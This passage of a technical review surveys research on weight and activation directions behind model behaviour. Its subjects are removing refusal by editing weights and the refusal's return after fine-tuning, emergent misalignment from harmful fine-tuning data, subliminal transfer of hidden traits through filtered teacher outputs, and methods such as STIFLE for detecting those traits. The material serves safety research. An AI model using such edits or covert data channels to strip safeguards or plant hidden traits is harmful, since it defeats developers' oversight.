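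Control datasets need to be matched as carefully as control directions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs almost every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. Across 104 adapters trained on the controls, its measure of misalignment changed by −0.02 on average, compared with 0.23 for the harmful counterparts. One control failed badly, with Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code reaching 0.28, which is above the average for the harmful datasets.

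A matched control can also show that a measure of behaviour is poor. In Nadaf's work, training on a mixture of bad data from four subject areas raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats (units of natural log-probability). Training on an equally large and varied mixture of harmless data raised it by 115 nats. Yet the judge found 26.9% of answers misaligned after the bad mixture and only 1.0% after the harmless one.

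The same experiment tested whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects makes misalignment worse. The four-subject mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding together four separately trained adapters did. But when Nadaf used the full margin, which also counts changes in the aligned answers, the mixture was 9.2 nats lower than the summed adapters. Using the judge, Nadaf also found no reliable increase over training on a single subject, so the effect depends heavily on the measure.

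### When the behaviour returns by another route

A model's behaviour may stop depending on a direction after further training, even if the direction passes these tests. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the five models whose refusal they had removed, using two methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

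| Model | Original | After the edit | After ordinary fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Ordinary fine-tuning restored much of the behaviour in every model and all of it in SOLAR. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different data, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves such edits better. In a second experiment, an edit that shortened answers lasted through reinforcement learning in all five models and through ordinary fine-tuning in three, perhaps because little in the data encouraged longer answers.

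One would expect fine-tuning to have reversed the edit where refusal returned. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the edit E, the weights after editing minus the original weights, with the later fine-tuning update F:

$$\text{fraction reversed} = -\frac{F \cdot E}{\|E\|^2}$$

For example, suppose the edit changes the weights by (−4, 0) and fine-tuning then changes them by (0.03, 2). Fine-tuning has reversed 0.12/16, or 0.75%, of the edit, even though its update is half as long as the edit. In the 20 real runs, fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit. The behaviour's recovery did not correlate significantly with how much of the original strength along the edited direction came back.

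Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited refusal direction as along random ones, but this change was nearly perpendicular to the pattern of weights that the edit had removed, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.071. The new weights may therefore write along the refusal direction again in response to different features of the input, or refusal may now depend on other directions entirely. Glass and colleagues favour the second explanation but didn't test it. Ablating the refusal direction again after fine-tuning would help to decide between the two, because refusals that still depend on it should disappear.

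Interventions during training can also have unexpected results. According to Nadaf's summary, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction from a 7-billion-parameter model's activations during fine-tuning, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to subtraction pushing the activations past zero along that direction, which the model learns to offset during training. Removing the component sets it to zero, so there is no such overshoot to offset. The experiment had one seed for each condition, but its result is a reason to test the finished model without the intervention, as Nadaf did.

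## Testing whether a direction recurs across training runs

Ablation and steering show what one trained model depends on. The direction could still be an accident of that run, because training with another random seed or slightly different data might produce the behaviour through other weights. To check, researchers retrain the model and look for the same direction. Retraining takes more compute than testing a finished model, but a direction that appears in only one run is of little use for monitoring models that nobody has examined yet.

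### Changing one thing at a time

Each new run changes one thing from a reference run, which can be the seed, the learning rate, the loss, the dataset or the base model. It makes sense to change the seed first, as a baseline. If two runs that differ only in their seeds have updates with a cosine similarity of 0.1, a similarity of 0.1 between runs on different datasets is no evidence that the data matters. Each harmful run also needs a matched harmless run as a control.

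The simplest comparison uses the whole updates:

$$\cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) = \frac{\langle \Delta_1, \Delta_2 \rangle}{\|\Delta_1\| \, \|\Delta_2\|}$$

The inner product covers every weight matrix, and for LoRA adapters each Δ is the product BA.

Singular value decomposition separates a weight update's output vectors u_i, the directions it writes along, from its input vectors v_i, which determine the inputs it responds to. We can compare two runs by the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by their leading output vectors. If these vectors are the columns of U₁ and U₂, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂. For example, the principal angles between a floor and a wall are 0° and 90°, because they share one line and are otherwise perpendicular.

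One can also add the average of the two updates to the original model and measure the loss. If the loss is much higher than with either update alone, there is a loss barrier between them, which suggests that the runs found different solutions. Finally, one can compare the models' answers to each prompt, since two models can give misaligned answers equally often but to different prompts.

### Seed, loss and learning rate in one model

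Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, followed much of this procedure for mathematical reasoning. They trained rank-32 adapters for the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B on solutions written by a larger model. Most runs used about 75,000 solutions and differed only in the loss:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on all the solutions.
- RFT trains only on the correct ones.
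- DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives it.
- Offline GRPO weights each solution by how its reward compares with that of other solutions to the same problem.
- DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse solution, and had only about 1,800 pairs.

The table gives the cosine similarities. The last row comes from a separate test at the lowest of three learning rates.

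| Runs compared | Whole update | Leading output direction | Leading input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RFT, same seed | 0.977 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| SFT and offline GRPO, same seed | 0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 |
| SFT and DFT, same seed | 0.57 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| SFT and DPO, same seed | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |
| SFT and SFT, two seeds | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

In that separate test, the updates from SFT and RFT at the same seed agreed even more closely, at 0.996. Updates from the same loss at two different seeds agreed at only 0.07 with the lowest learning rate and 0.36 with the highest rate, which was a hundred times the lowest. Changing the seed therefore altered the update far more than switching from SFT to RFT did. These figures are rough because the test used only two seeds, but the gap is large.

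The last two rows have almost the same whole-update cosine for opposite reasons. DPO writes along a different direction from SFT, whereas the two SFT runs write along nearly the same direction but respond to different input vectors. Averaging the updates from the two seeds changed the loss by only 0.004, so there was no loss barrier between them.

Nikolich and colleagues report a barrier between the model trained with DPO and one trained with another loss similar to SFT. But the loss values they give along the path (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) rise to the DPO model's own loss without exceeding it. Their test also measures how probable the bare answer is straight after the question, which penalises the DPO model because it learned to write long solutions first. Yet the DPO model solved the most school mathematics problems, 93.5% compared with 87 to 88% for the others.

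The learning rate also affects the update's direction. Raising it tenfold made the update about three times as long and gave it a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the original update. The DPO run used a tenth of the other runs' learning rate and a smaller dataset, so its low cosine similarity with SFT reflects these differences as well as the change of loss.

The source of the training text may affect the direction of the update more than the loss does. Online GRPO, where the model learns from solutions it writes itself, produced an update with a cosine similarity of only 0.025 to the SFT update at the same seed. For offline GRPO, which has a similar loss but used the fixed solutions, the similarity was 0.74. Some of the agreement between the updates from the offline losses therefore seems to come from their shared training data.

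### Why adapters from different seeds look unrelated

For two rank-1 updates made of unit vectors,

$$\cos(u_1 v_1^\top, \, u_2 v_2^\top) = (u_1 \cdot u_2)(v_1 \cdot v_2)$$

For the two seeds, this product is 0.99 × 0.07 ≈ 0.07, the same as the cosine of the whole updates. If two adapters share the output vector u exactly but have random input vectors in n dimensions, the cosine similarity of their updates is typically about 1/√n in size. For n = 2,500, close to the width of Qwen3-4B, that is 0.02, so the updates are nearly perpendicular even though both adapters write only along u.

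The randomness comes from A, which confines the first training step to the few dimensions it spans. If G is the loss gradient for the full weight matrix, the update after that step is

$$\Delta W = -c \, G A^\top A$$

where c collects the constants and AᵀA roughly projects each row of G onto those r dimensions. Suppose G = −ugᵀ, which means that the loss falls if the matrix writes along u for inputs similar to g. The adapter then writes along u in response to AᵀAg instead of g. With r = 32 and n = 2,500, each seed keeps about 1.3% of the squared length of g, in its own random subspace. The expected cosine similarity between what two seeds keep is r/n, or about 0.013, with chance variation of around 0.02. Later steps also train A, which probably explains why the seeds agreed better at the highest learning rate.

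Two such adapters can still respond to the training data in the same way. In a toy case with two input dimensions, adapter 1 has the input vector (1, 0) and adapter 2 has (0, 1), so the cosine similarity of the two vectors is zero.

| Input | Adapter 1 adds | Adapter 2 adds | Their average adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3u | 3u | 3u |
| (3, 0) | 3u | 0 | 1.5u |

If the training data contains only inputs like (3, 3), the adapters are equally good and there is no loss barrier between them. The average of their updates is 0.71 times as long as either one but has the same effect on those inputs. The two adapters differ completely on the input (3, 0).

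This limits what we can conclude about other behaviours from the absence of a barrier in the Qwen3-4B experiment, because the test used mathematics problems similar to the training data. Emergent misalignment appears on inputs unlike the training data, where adapters from two seeds could easily diverge, so researchers have to measure it separately for each seed. Disagreement caused by matrix A is specific to adapters, because fine-tuning all the weights doesn't involve that matrix.

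### Fifteen seeds compared layer by layer

Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared many more seeds in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, though in an unusual setting. They trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text, to predict brain scans of people watching television. They used 15 seeds, which gave 105 pairs of adapters. The table shows how well the changes from the original model agreed at successive levels, averaged over the pairs.

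| What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Change in one adapted matrix's output | 0.151 |
| Change in activations after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| Change in activations after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Change in activations at layer 32, used for the predictions | 0.860 |
| Change in predicted brain responses | 0.934 |

The first five values are cosine similarities and the last is a correlation. The updates were large, with leading singular values 0.6 to 0.8 times those of the original matrices, so the low agreement between weights doesn't mean that training barely changed them.

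It isn't clear why the runs agree more at deeper layers. A model in which each layer's change includes independent noise that averages out across layers overestimated the agreement. Fitted to the first layer, it predicted 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, but the measured value was 0.43 to 0.54.

The adapters were also nearly interchangeable. Combining one adapter with a prediction layer trained alongside a different adapter lowered the average score by only 0.0012, from about 0.326.

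Ying and colleagues recommend comparing adapters by their activations instead of their weights. This is sensible for whole updates, but the output directions in the Qwen3-4B experiment show that some similarities in the weights can persist across seeds. The study also compared the brain-scan adapters on the same predictions they were all trained to make, so their strong agreement doesn't guarantee similar side effects elsewhere.

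### Activation directions that depend on the seed

Activation directions can also vary between seeds, even without an adapter. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by gradient descent. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to predict the outputs of a Python function known only by a codename, then had to describe the function. Adding a single vector at the codename was often enough for this. But the vectors from five training runs on the same function had low cosine similarities with one another. They also had low cosine similarities with the vector found by subtracting the activations for the codename from those for the function's real name.

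Comparing directions by meaning can show more agreement between runs. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) extracted sets of vectors from medical and safety data, then repeated the extraction with another seed. The new vectors represented broadly the same concepts, such as disease, hacking and explosives, but their number and the detail of individual concepts changed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* how different vectors can have the same effect. To first order, adding v to a layer's activations changes the model's output scores by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if only the first of two coordinates affects the output, (1, 0) and (1, 3) are equivalent although their cosine similarity is 0.32.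 The same applies to weight directions. If the gradient of the behaviour measure is (1, 0), the updates (1, 3) and (1, −3) change the behaviour equally to first order but have a cosine similarity of −0.8.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They computed two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One was the mean difference between contrasting prompts, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. After steering, the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case.

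Two vectors will also produce similar scores if both have little effect. The sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary, so the opposite direction is equally valid and, to first order, has the opposite effect. Similar scores from such vectors therefore suggest weak steering at least as much as they suggest equivalent vectors. To rule out weak steering, one would first need to show that each vector clearly changes the trait compared with no steering.

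### Emergent misalignment across datasets: the weights

Daniel Arturi and colleagues reported in 2025 that models made emergently misaligned by different datasets share subspaces of weight space. This is the most direct evidence that different harmful datasets produce related weight changes, but its strength depends partly on whether the adapters' A matrices started with the same values.

Adapters with the same initial A can overlap in their input directions whatever they learn. For example, the leading input directions of DPO and SFT adapters for Qwen3-4B had a similarity of 0.66 to 0.70, while their leading output directions had a similarity of only 0.11. A explains only part of the input agreement, because random directions within a shared 32-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.18. When the initial matrices differ, even two runs on the same dataset can look unrelated.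 A good test of shared weight subspaces would compare output directions across several seeds for each dataset and include harmless fine-tunes.

The harmless fine-tunes are necessary because updates can be similar for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. In the earlier example with one weight for formatting and one for harmful advice, the harmful and harmless updates were (6, 2) and (6, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.88, although the first makes harmful advice more likely and the second makes it less likely. A high cosine similarity between two harmful updates could also come mainly from a shared style of answer.

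Changes in cosine similarity during training may also be an unreliable sign of changes in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for signs in the adapters that a model was becoming misaligned. It found occasional local changes in the adapters' cosine similarities and gradient sizes, but these were inconsistent and did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

The behaviour was sensitive to superficial properties of the data. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers normalised the data without changing its meaning, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. One should therefore check that the behaviour recurs when the wording or format of the data changes slightly before asking whether a direction recurs.

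### Emergent misalignment across datasets: the activations

There is more evidence about activation directions, but it doesn't show whether directions in the weights recur. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that training on different harmful datasets leads to the same activation direction. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model by subtracting one average activation from another. The directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

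Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that the datasets behind this result (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations) all pair a request for advice with a harmful reply. They therefore extracted directions from models trained on other kinds of data, including insecure code and the advice rewritten as code. The table shows the cosine similarities, averaged over layers.

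| Base model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
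| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The most informative row compares the same medical advice in two formats. The two directions are much less similar than those for medical advice and unpopular tastes in the chat format, so format has a large effect on the extracted direction. It also affects behaviour, since the code format produced on average about half as much misalignment as the advice format in these experiments.

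Li and colleagues then tested whether the directions were interchangeable. OLMo 3.1 32B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction at one layer lowered the rate to 1.30%. When they instead ablated the direction from the insecure-code model, the rate rose to 15.28%.

The increase is hard to explain. If the two nearly perpendicular directions had unrelated effects, one would expect the ablation to change the rate little, but the rate tripled. Perhaps the insecure-code direction contains something that normally restrains harmful answers in the medical model. The measure also counts misaligned answers only if they are coherent, so the rate could rise if the ablation made more of them coherent. None of the three reported conditions ablates a random direction, which would show how much an arbitrary ablation changes the rate.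 Still, the result is strong evidence against using one model's direction as a general remedy. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation of a direction from a differently trained model also supports this conclusion.

The amount of misalignment on each prompt also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more "evil" answers. If two datasets lie in different parts of activation space, models trained on them may be misaligned on different prompts even if their overall rates of misalignment match. The correlation partly reflects the form of the prompts, because open-ended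 questions also tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets.

#### Shared attention heads

Two models can have similar activation directions but produce them in different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards the misaligned model's own direction.

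Of the 368 heads tested in each model, three were among the top five for all three models. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, perhaps because heads just below the measured layer affect it most. Even if five heads were chosen at random from those six layers in each model, the three sets would share only about 0.014 heads on average.

Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions reduced the misaligned answers. The random control replaced the same number of heads in each layer.

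| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Heads in the same position can do different things, so Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads between the misaligned models. The copied outputs restored on average 59 to 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is a stronger test of recurrence than cosine similarity because it checks whether what one model has learned also works in another.

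However, the experiment used only nine test prompts, and the medical model wrote all the answers used to compute the directions and preferences. All three datasets contain advice, so the result can't settle the disagreement about code. The obvious next steps would be to test a model trained on insecure code and to rank the heads in a harmless fine-tune to see whether the same three matter there.

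### Why broad misalignment may be the easier solution

A direction might recur because training can reach it more easily than the alternatives. Soligo and colleagues argued this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), which compares broad misalignment with misalignment confined to the training task.

A toy model shows how the broad solution could have an advantage. Suppose one weight makes harmful advice more likely on every subject and another makes it more likely only for cars. The training data contains harmful car advice, whose log-probability has gradient (3, 1) with respect to these two weights. Following the gradient until the log-probability rises by 10 gives the update (3, 1), which has length about 3.2. The general weight accounts for nine tenths of the improvement. Getting the same improvement from the car weight alone takes the update (0, 10), more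 than three times as long. In a short fine-tuning run, the model will therefore mostly learn the general behaviour, although nothing in the data requires it.

If the gradient were (1, 3), the model would mostly learn the narrow behaviour, so the argument depends on the original model being more sensitive to changes in a general disposition than to changes in one subject. Pre-training could cause this if the model had already learned from stories about villains to connect many kinds of harmful behaviour.

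Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a different solution by changing the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that was better aligned on other subjects and had a similar or lower training loss. This fits the claim that the broad solution is hard to avoid, but a search over schedules could have missed a narrow solution that training with a different loss would reach.

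Ease of learning also doesn't imply a unique weight direction. Many weight updates could strengthen the same general disposition. For example, adapters trained from different seeds can write along the same output direction but respond to different input vectors. And if the data affects which solution is easy to learn, training on insecure code and training on medical advice may each lead to a different broad solution.

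### Comparing different base models

One can't directly compare weight updates made to different base models. The models may have different numbers of weights, and even when the numbers match, weights at the same position in two separately trained models may have different roles. A cosine similarity between the two updates would therefore be meaningless.

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compare what fine-tuning does to the models' outputs instead. They studied models that match images with text by converting both into vectors. For fixed sets of images x_i and text prompts p_j, they record how fine-tuning changes each match:

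$$D_{ij} = \langle f_{\text{ft}}(x_i), g(p_j) \rangle - \langle f_{\text{pre}}(x_i), g(p_j) \rangle$$

Here f is the image encoder, from either before or after fine-tuning, and g is the text encoder. Both convert their inputs to vectors. The table D has the same shape for every model, so one can compare two models' tables by cosine similarity even if the models have nothing else in common.

Across six base models and eight image classification tasks, tables for the same task in different models had an average similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for different tasks in the same model. Fine-tuning on a task therefore had a partly consistent effect across models. However, two tasks that both involve satellite and aerial images had a similarity of 0.573 within one model, which is higher than the average for the same task in different models.

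An average of 0.473 leaves plenty of room for differences. If each table is the sum of a shared part s and an unrelated part e specific to the model, and the unrelated parts are of equal size, the expected similarity is

$$\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

For this to equal 0.473, e must be about 1.06 times as long as s, so the part specific to each model is slightly larger than the part they share. The shared part was still useful. When Park and Cho edited a model to reproduce tables from two other models, it gained 74 to 80% as much accuracy as it did from its own tables.

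For emergent misalignment, a similar table could list how fine-tuning changes the log-probability of fixed harmful and harmless answers to a common set of prompts. Subtracting the table for a matched harmless fine-tune would remove changes due only to format. If the resulting tables agreed across base models, this would show that the models had learned similar behaviour from the data, but not that they had learned it through one direction, because the tables contain only the effects of the weight changes.

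## Finding the examples that push along a direction

Once researchers have a weight direction for a behaviour, they can project each training step onto it to look for the training examples that moved the model along that direction.

### Adding up the pushes

Let v be a weight direction of length one. With plain gradient descent and batches of b examples, the push of an example z along v is

$$p_v(z) = -\sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, v \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

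where the sum covers the steps that use z. Together, the pushes make up the model's whole movement along v. TracIn has the same form, but replaces v with the gradient of the behaviour measure at each checkpoint. Projection also needs little storage, because each example is reduced to one number. By contrast, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* compared 800 insecure and educational code examples with one another, and each gradient had over 26 million entries for a single weight matrix.

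The top-ranked examples may account for less than half of a model's movement along a direction. Suppose ten examples push the model by 0.5 each and a hundred others push it by 0.1 each. The ten contribute 5 in total and the hundred contribute 10, so deleting the top ten would remove only a third of the movement.

Errors in the scores make the weak examples even harder to find one at a time. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, a true push of 0.1 is too small to detect from a single score. Among 1,000 further examples with no push at all, about 48 would score above 0.5 by chance. But the total for the hundred weak examples would still be detectable, because its expected value is 10 and its standard deviation is only 3.

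It makes sense to add up the examples' scores by source, topic or format, and to compare each total with the totals of random groups of the same size. Researchers should define the groups before looking at the scores, since any group chosen for its high scores will have a high total. The total also doesn't predict what deleting the group would do, because similar examples left in the training data might then push harder.

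Real data can include some examples that contribute strongly and others that contribute weakly, as in the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied. They also found that the examples causing the most misalignment differ between models, so a list of such examples made for one model may not apply to another.

### Distance to the final weights

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score examples without choosing a behaviour or a fixed direction. They ask how much closer each update brought the model to the weights θ* at the end of training. For an update Δ_t, the reduction in squared distance is

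$$\|\theta^* - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^* - \theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2 \Delta_t \cdot (\theta^* - \theta_t) - \|\Delta_t\|^2$$

The first term is a projection onto the path that remains, which changes at every step. The second penalises long updates, which can overshoot. If Δ_{t,k} is the part of the update due to example k, the example's score is

$$2 \Delta_{t,k} \cdot (\theta^* - \theta_t) - \Delta_{t,k} \cdot \Delta_t$$

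These scores add up to the batch's score.

The earlier one-weight training run shows how this differs from projection onto a fixed direction. The weight started at 0, and steps on the numbers 10, 1, 2 and 3 moved it in turn to 5, 3, 2.5 and 2.75.

| Training number | Push in the upward direction | Reduction in squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

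The 10 pushed the weight up furthest, but past its final value. The 1 gets the highest distance score because it moved the weight back toward that value, even though it pushed against the overall movement.

Few developers save the weights after every step, so Nishida and colleagues treat all the examples between two checkpoints as if training had used them at the first checkpoint. To check this approximation, they retrained three stretches of the run for a model with 70 million weights. The rank correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

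They then studied 18 training runs of Pythia and PolyPythia, open models with up to 12 billion weights and 154 checkpoints per run. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the average score peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, generally no more than 1% of examples moved the model away from its final weights, but near the end 8 to 10% did. Science and computing texts were common among the lowest-scoring examples in the first half of training and became more common among the highest-scoring ones later, while literature shifted the other way. Difficult texts, which a larger model predicted poorly, mattered most in the middle of training.

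The shift from literature to science was broadly the same across model sizes and seeds, apart from one run with known training problems. This result fits some developers' practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pre-training. But the runs used a fixed mixture of data, so they don't show that changing the mixture would improve a model.

The distance score is useful for describing a whole training run because it doesn't require choosing a behaviour to trace. When Nishida and colleagues computed TracIn-style scores, the results depended heavily on which subject they used for the test loss, and the shift did not appear consistently. But because the distance score isn't tied to a behaviour, it can't show which examples taught a model to give harmful advice. The score also depends on where training stopped. Using step 140,000 as the endpoint hardly changed the rankings (a rank correlation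 of 0.997), but much earlier endpoints gave markedly different ones. Distance also depends on how one writes the weights, for instance as a LoRA adapter's two factors or as their product.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs, although the outputs show no sign of it. In an example from Alex Cloud and colleagues, a teacher with a preference for owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. Reading the examples doesn't show which ones passed on the preference, since each is only a list of numbers.

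Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher in weight space, provided both started from the same weights. For squared error the reason is short. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + δ, and let J be the derivatives of the outputs on some input with respect to the weights. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, so a gradient step on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. Its push along δ is

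$$\delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \delta = \eta \, \|J \delta\|^2$$

which is never negative. The input affects how large the push is, but every input pushes towards the teacher or not at all. This resembles the hundred weak examples more than the ten strong ones. Students usually train on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's full output, which adds noise, so individual examples can still push the wrong way.

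Even so, the trait may depend on a small share of the tokens. Simon Schrodi and colleagues compared teachers with different favourite animals and found that, when the teachers always choose their most probable token, their outputs differ at only a few "divergence tokens". Excluding these tokens from the training loss largely prevents the transfer. Finding them requires teachers with other traits for comparison, which someone investigating an unknown trait may not have.

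In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods can find the data responsible for subliminal learning. They used number sequences to teach three models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, a preference for each of three animals. They scored the data with EK-FAC and two versions of gradient similarity, and ranked it by score. They then trained new models on each tenth of the ranking, repeating every run with ten seeds.

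EK-FAC was the best of the three methods at scoring single tokens. The difference between training on the highest-scoring tenth of tokens and the lowest was 0.25 to 1.30 times the full effect of fine-tuning, depending on the model and animal. In Qwen2.5-3B, training on the top tenth taught the preference for dogs as strongly as training on all the data, but the difference between the two tenths was smaller for elephants. Only 20% of the divergence tokens for dogs were in the top tenth, twice as many as in a random tenth.

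Scoring whole sequences worked less well, and for OLMo 3 7B it was close to useless for every animal except dogs, possibly because averaging over a sequence dilutes the few tokens that matter. The sign of the scores was also unreliable. In some settings, training on the tokens with the most negative scores taught the preference about as well as training on those with the most positive scores. Attribution can find data that a reader would miss, but Weckbecker and colleagues couldn't explain why it worked for some animals and models but not others.

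### STIFLE

Attribution to single tokens requires knowing the trait, because the query has to mention the animal. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method called STIFLE to look for an unknown trait in the weights. One teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the same base model is fine-tuned on each dataset. The trait should appear about equally in every weight update, while the task-specific skills should vary.

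If Δ_j is the update from dataset j, its coefficient along a unit direction v is c_j(v) = Δ_j · v. The inconsistency of v is the variance of these coefficients divided by the square of their mean:

$$\rho(v) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_j \, c_j(v)}{\bar c(v)^2}$$

It is zero if every dataset moves the model equally far along v. To estimate the trait direction, STIFLE multiplies the mean update by the inverse of the updates' covariance matrix S:

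$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1} \bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1} \bar\Delta\|}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and the first controls the trait while the second controls a skill. Four datasets give the updates (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 6) and (1.1, 6). Their mean is (1, 4), which points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.01 and 4 and the covariance is zero, so multiplying the mean by S⁻¹ gives (100, 1), which is almost exactly the trait direction. The inconsistency is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill.

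#### What STIFLE assumes

Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate lies close to the trait direction if several conditions hold. The trait must have the same sign in every update and be much more consistent than any shared skill. Its strength must not rise or fall with those skills across datasets, and the task-specific parts of the updates must roughly cancel in the mean. The proof also assumes that the shared skills move the weights at least as far as the trait does. If the trait dominates, the plain mean already approximates its direction.

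STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait. With nine updates in a space of about 20 million dimensions, there is nearly always a direction along which all nine have the same coefficient. For example, the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) have nothing in common, but both have the coefficient 0.71 along (0.71, 0.71). A low inconsistency is therefore not evidence of a trait by itself, and the evidence has to come from changing the model along the direction. The teacher's ordinary style could also be consistent across datasets. Since LoRA adapters with different initial A matrices look nearly unrelated, the adapters should probably all start from the same A matrix.

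#### The experiments

Egan and colleagues tested whether a teacher model could transmit a preference for each of nine animals to a student through ten tasks. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-8 adapters, and the teacher was the same model with a system prompt that told it to love an animal. Six tasks continue lists of numbers, names, colours, musical instruments, minerals or chemical elements, and the others involve code, mathematics, common-sense questions and news summaries. Each student trained on up to 10,000 examples after filters had removed references to the animal. All ten tasks transmitted preferences, though not for every animal. The summaries transmitted the preference for whales almost every time but never the preference for giraffes.

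To test STIFLE on one task, the researchers estimated û from the other nine adapters and subtracted a multiple of its component from the remaining adapter's update Δ:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha \, (\Delta \cdot \hat u) \, \hat u$$

Setting α to 1 removes the component completely. For owls and butterflies on five tasks, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference while the model still performed the task. The estimate did not use data from the task being tested, so this is good evidence that the adapters share something related to the animal. But Egan and colleagues did not compare û with the plain mean update or a random direction, so it is unclear how much the correction for variance helps.

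Egan and colleagues also raised α to 10. With α between about 1 and 5, the animal preference returned and task performance fell sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when asked for its least favourite animal or about unrelated subjects. They suggest using this effect to identify an unknown trait. The result is odd because an α above 1 reverses the component along û instead of strengthening it. If û were simply a direction for liking the animal, we would expect the reversed model to avoid naming it.

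The same system prompt produced the trait in every dataset, which fits the assumption of consistency. A backdoor that appears only after a trigger phrase might not meet that assumption, and the researchers did not test one. They also did not project individual training examples onto û, which would be the natural way to connect STIFLE with attribution and show whether a few examples or nearly all of them carry the trait.

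### Attributing a learned policy

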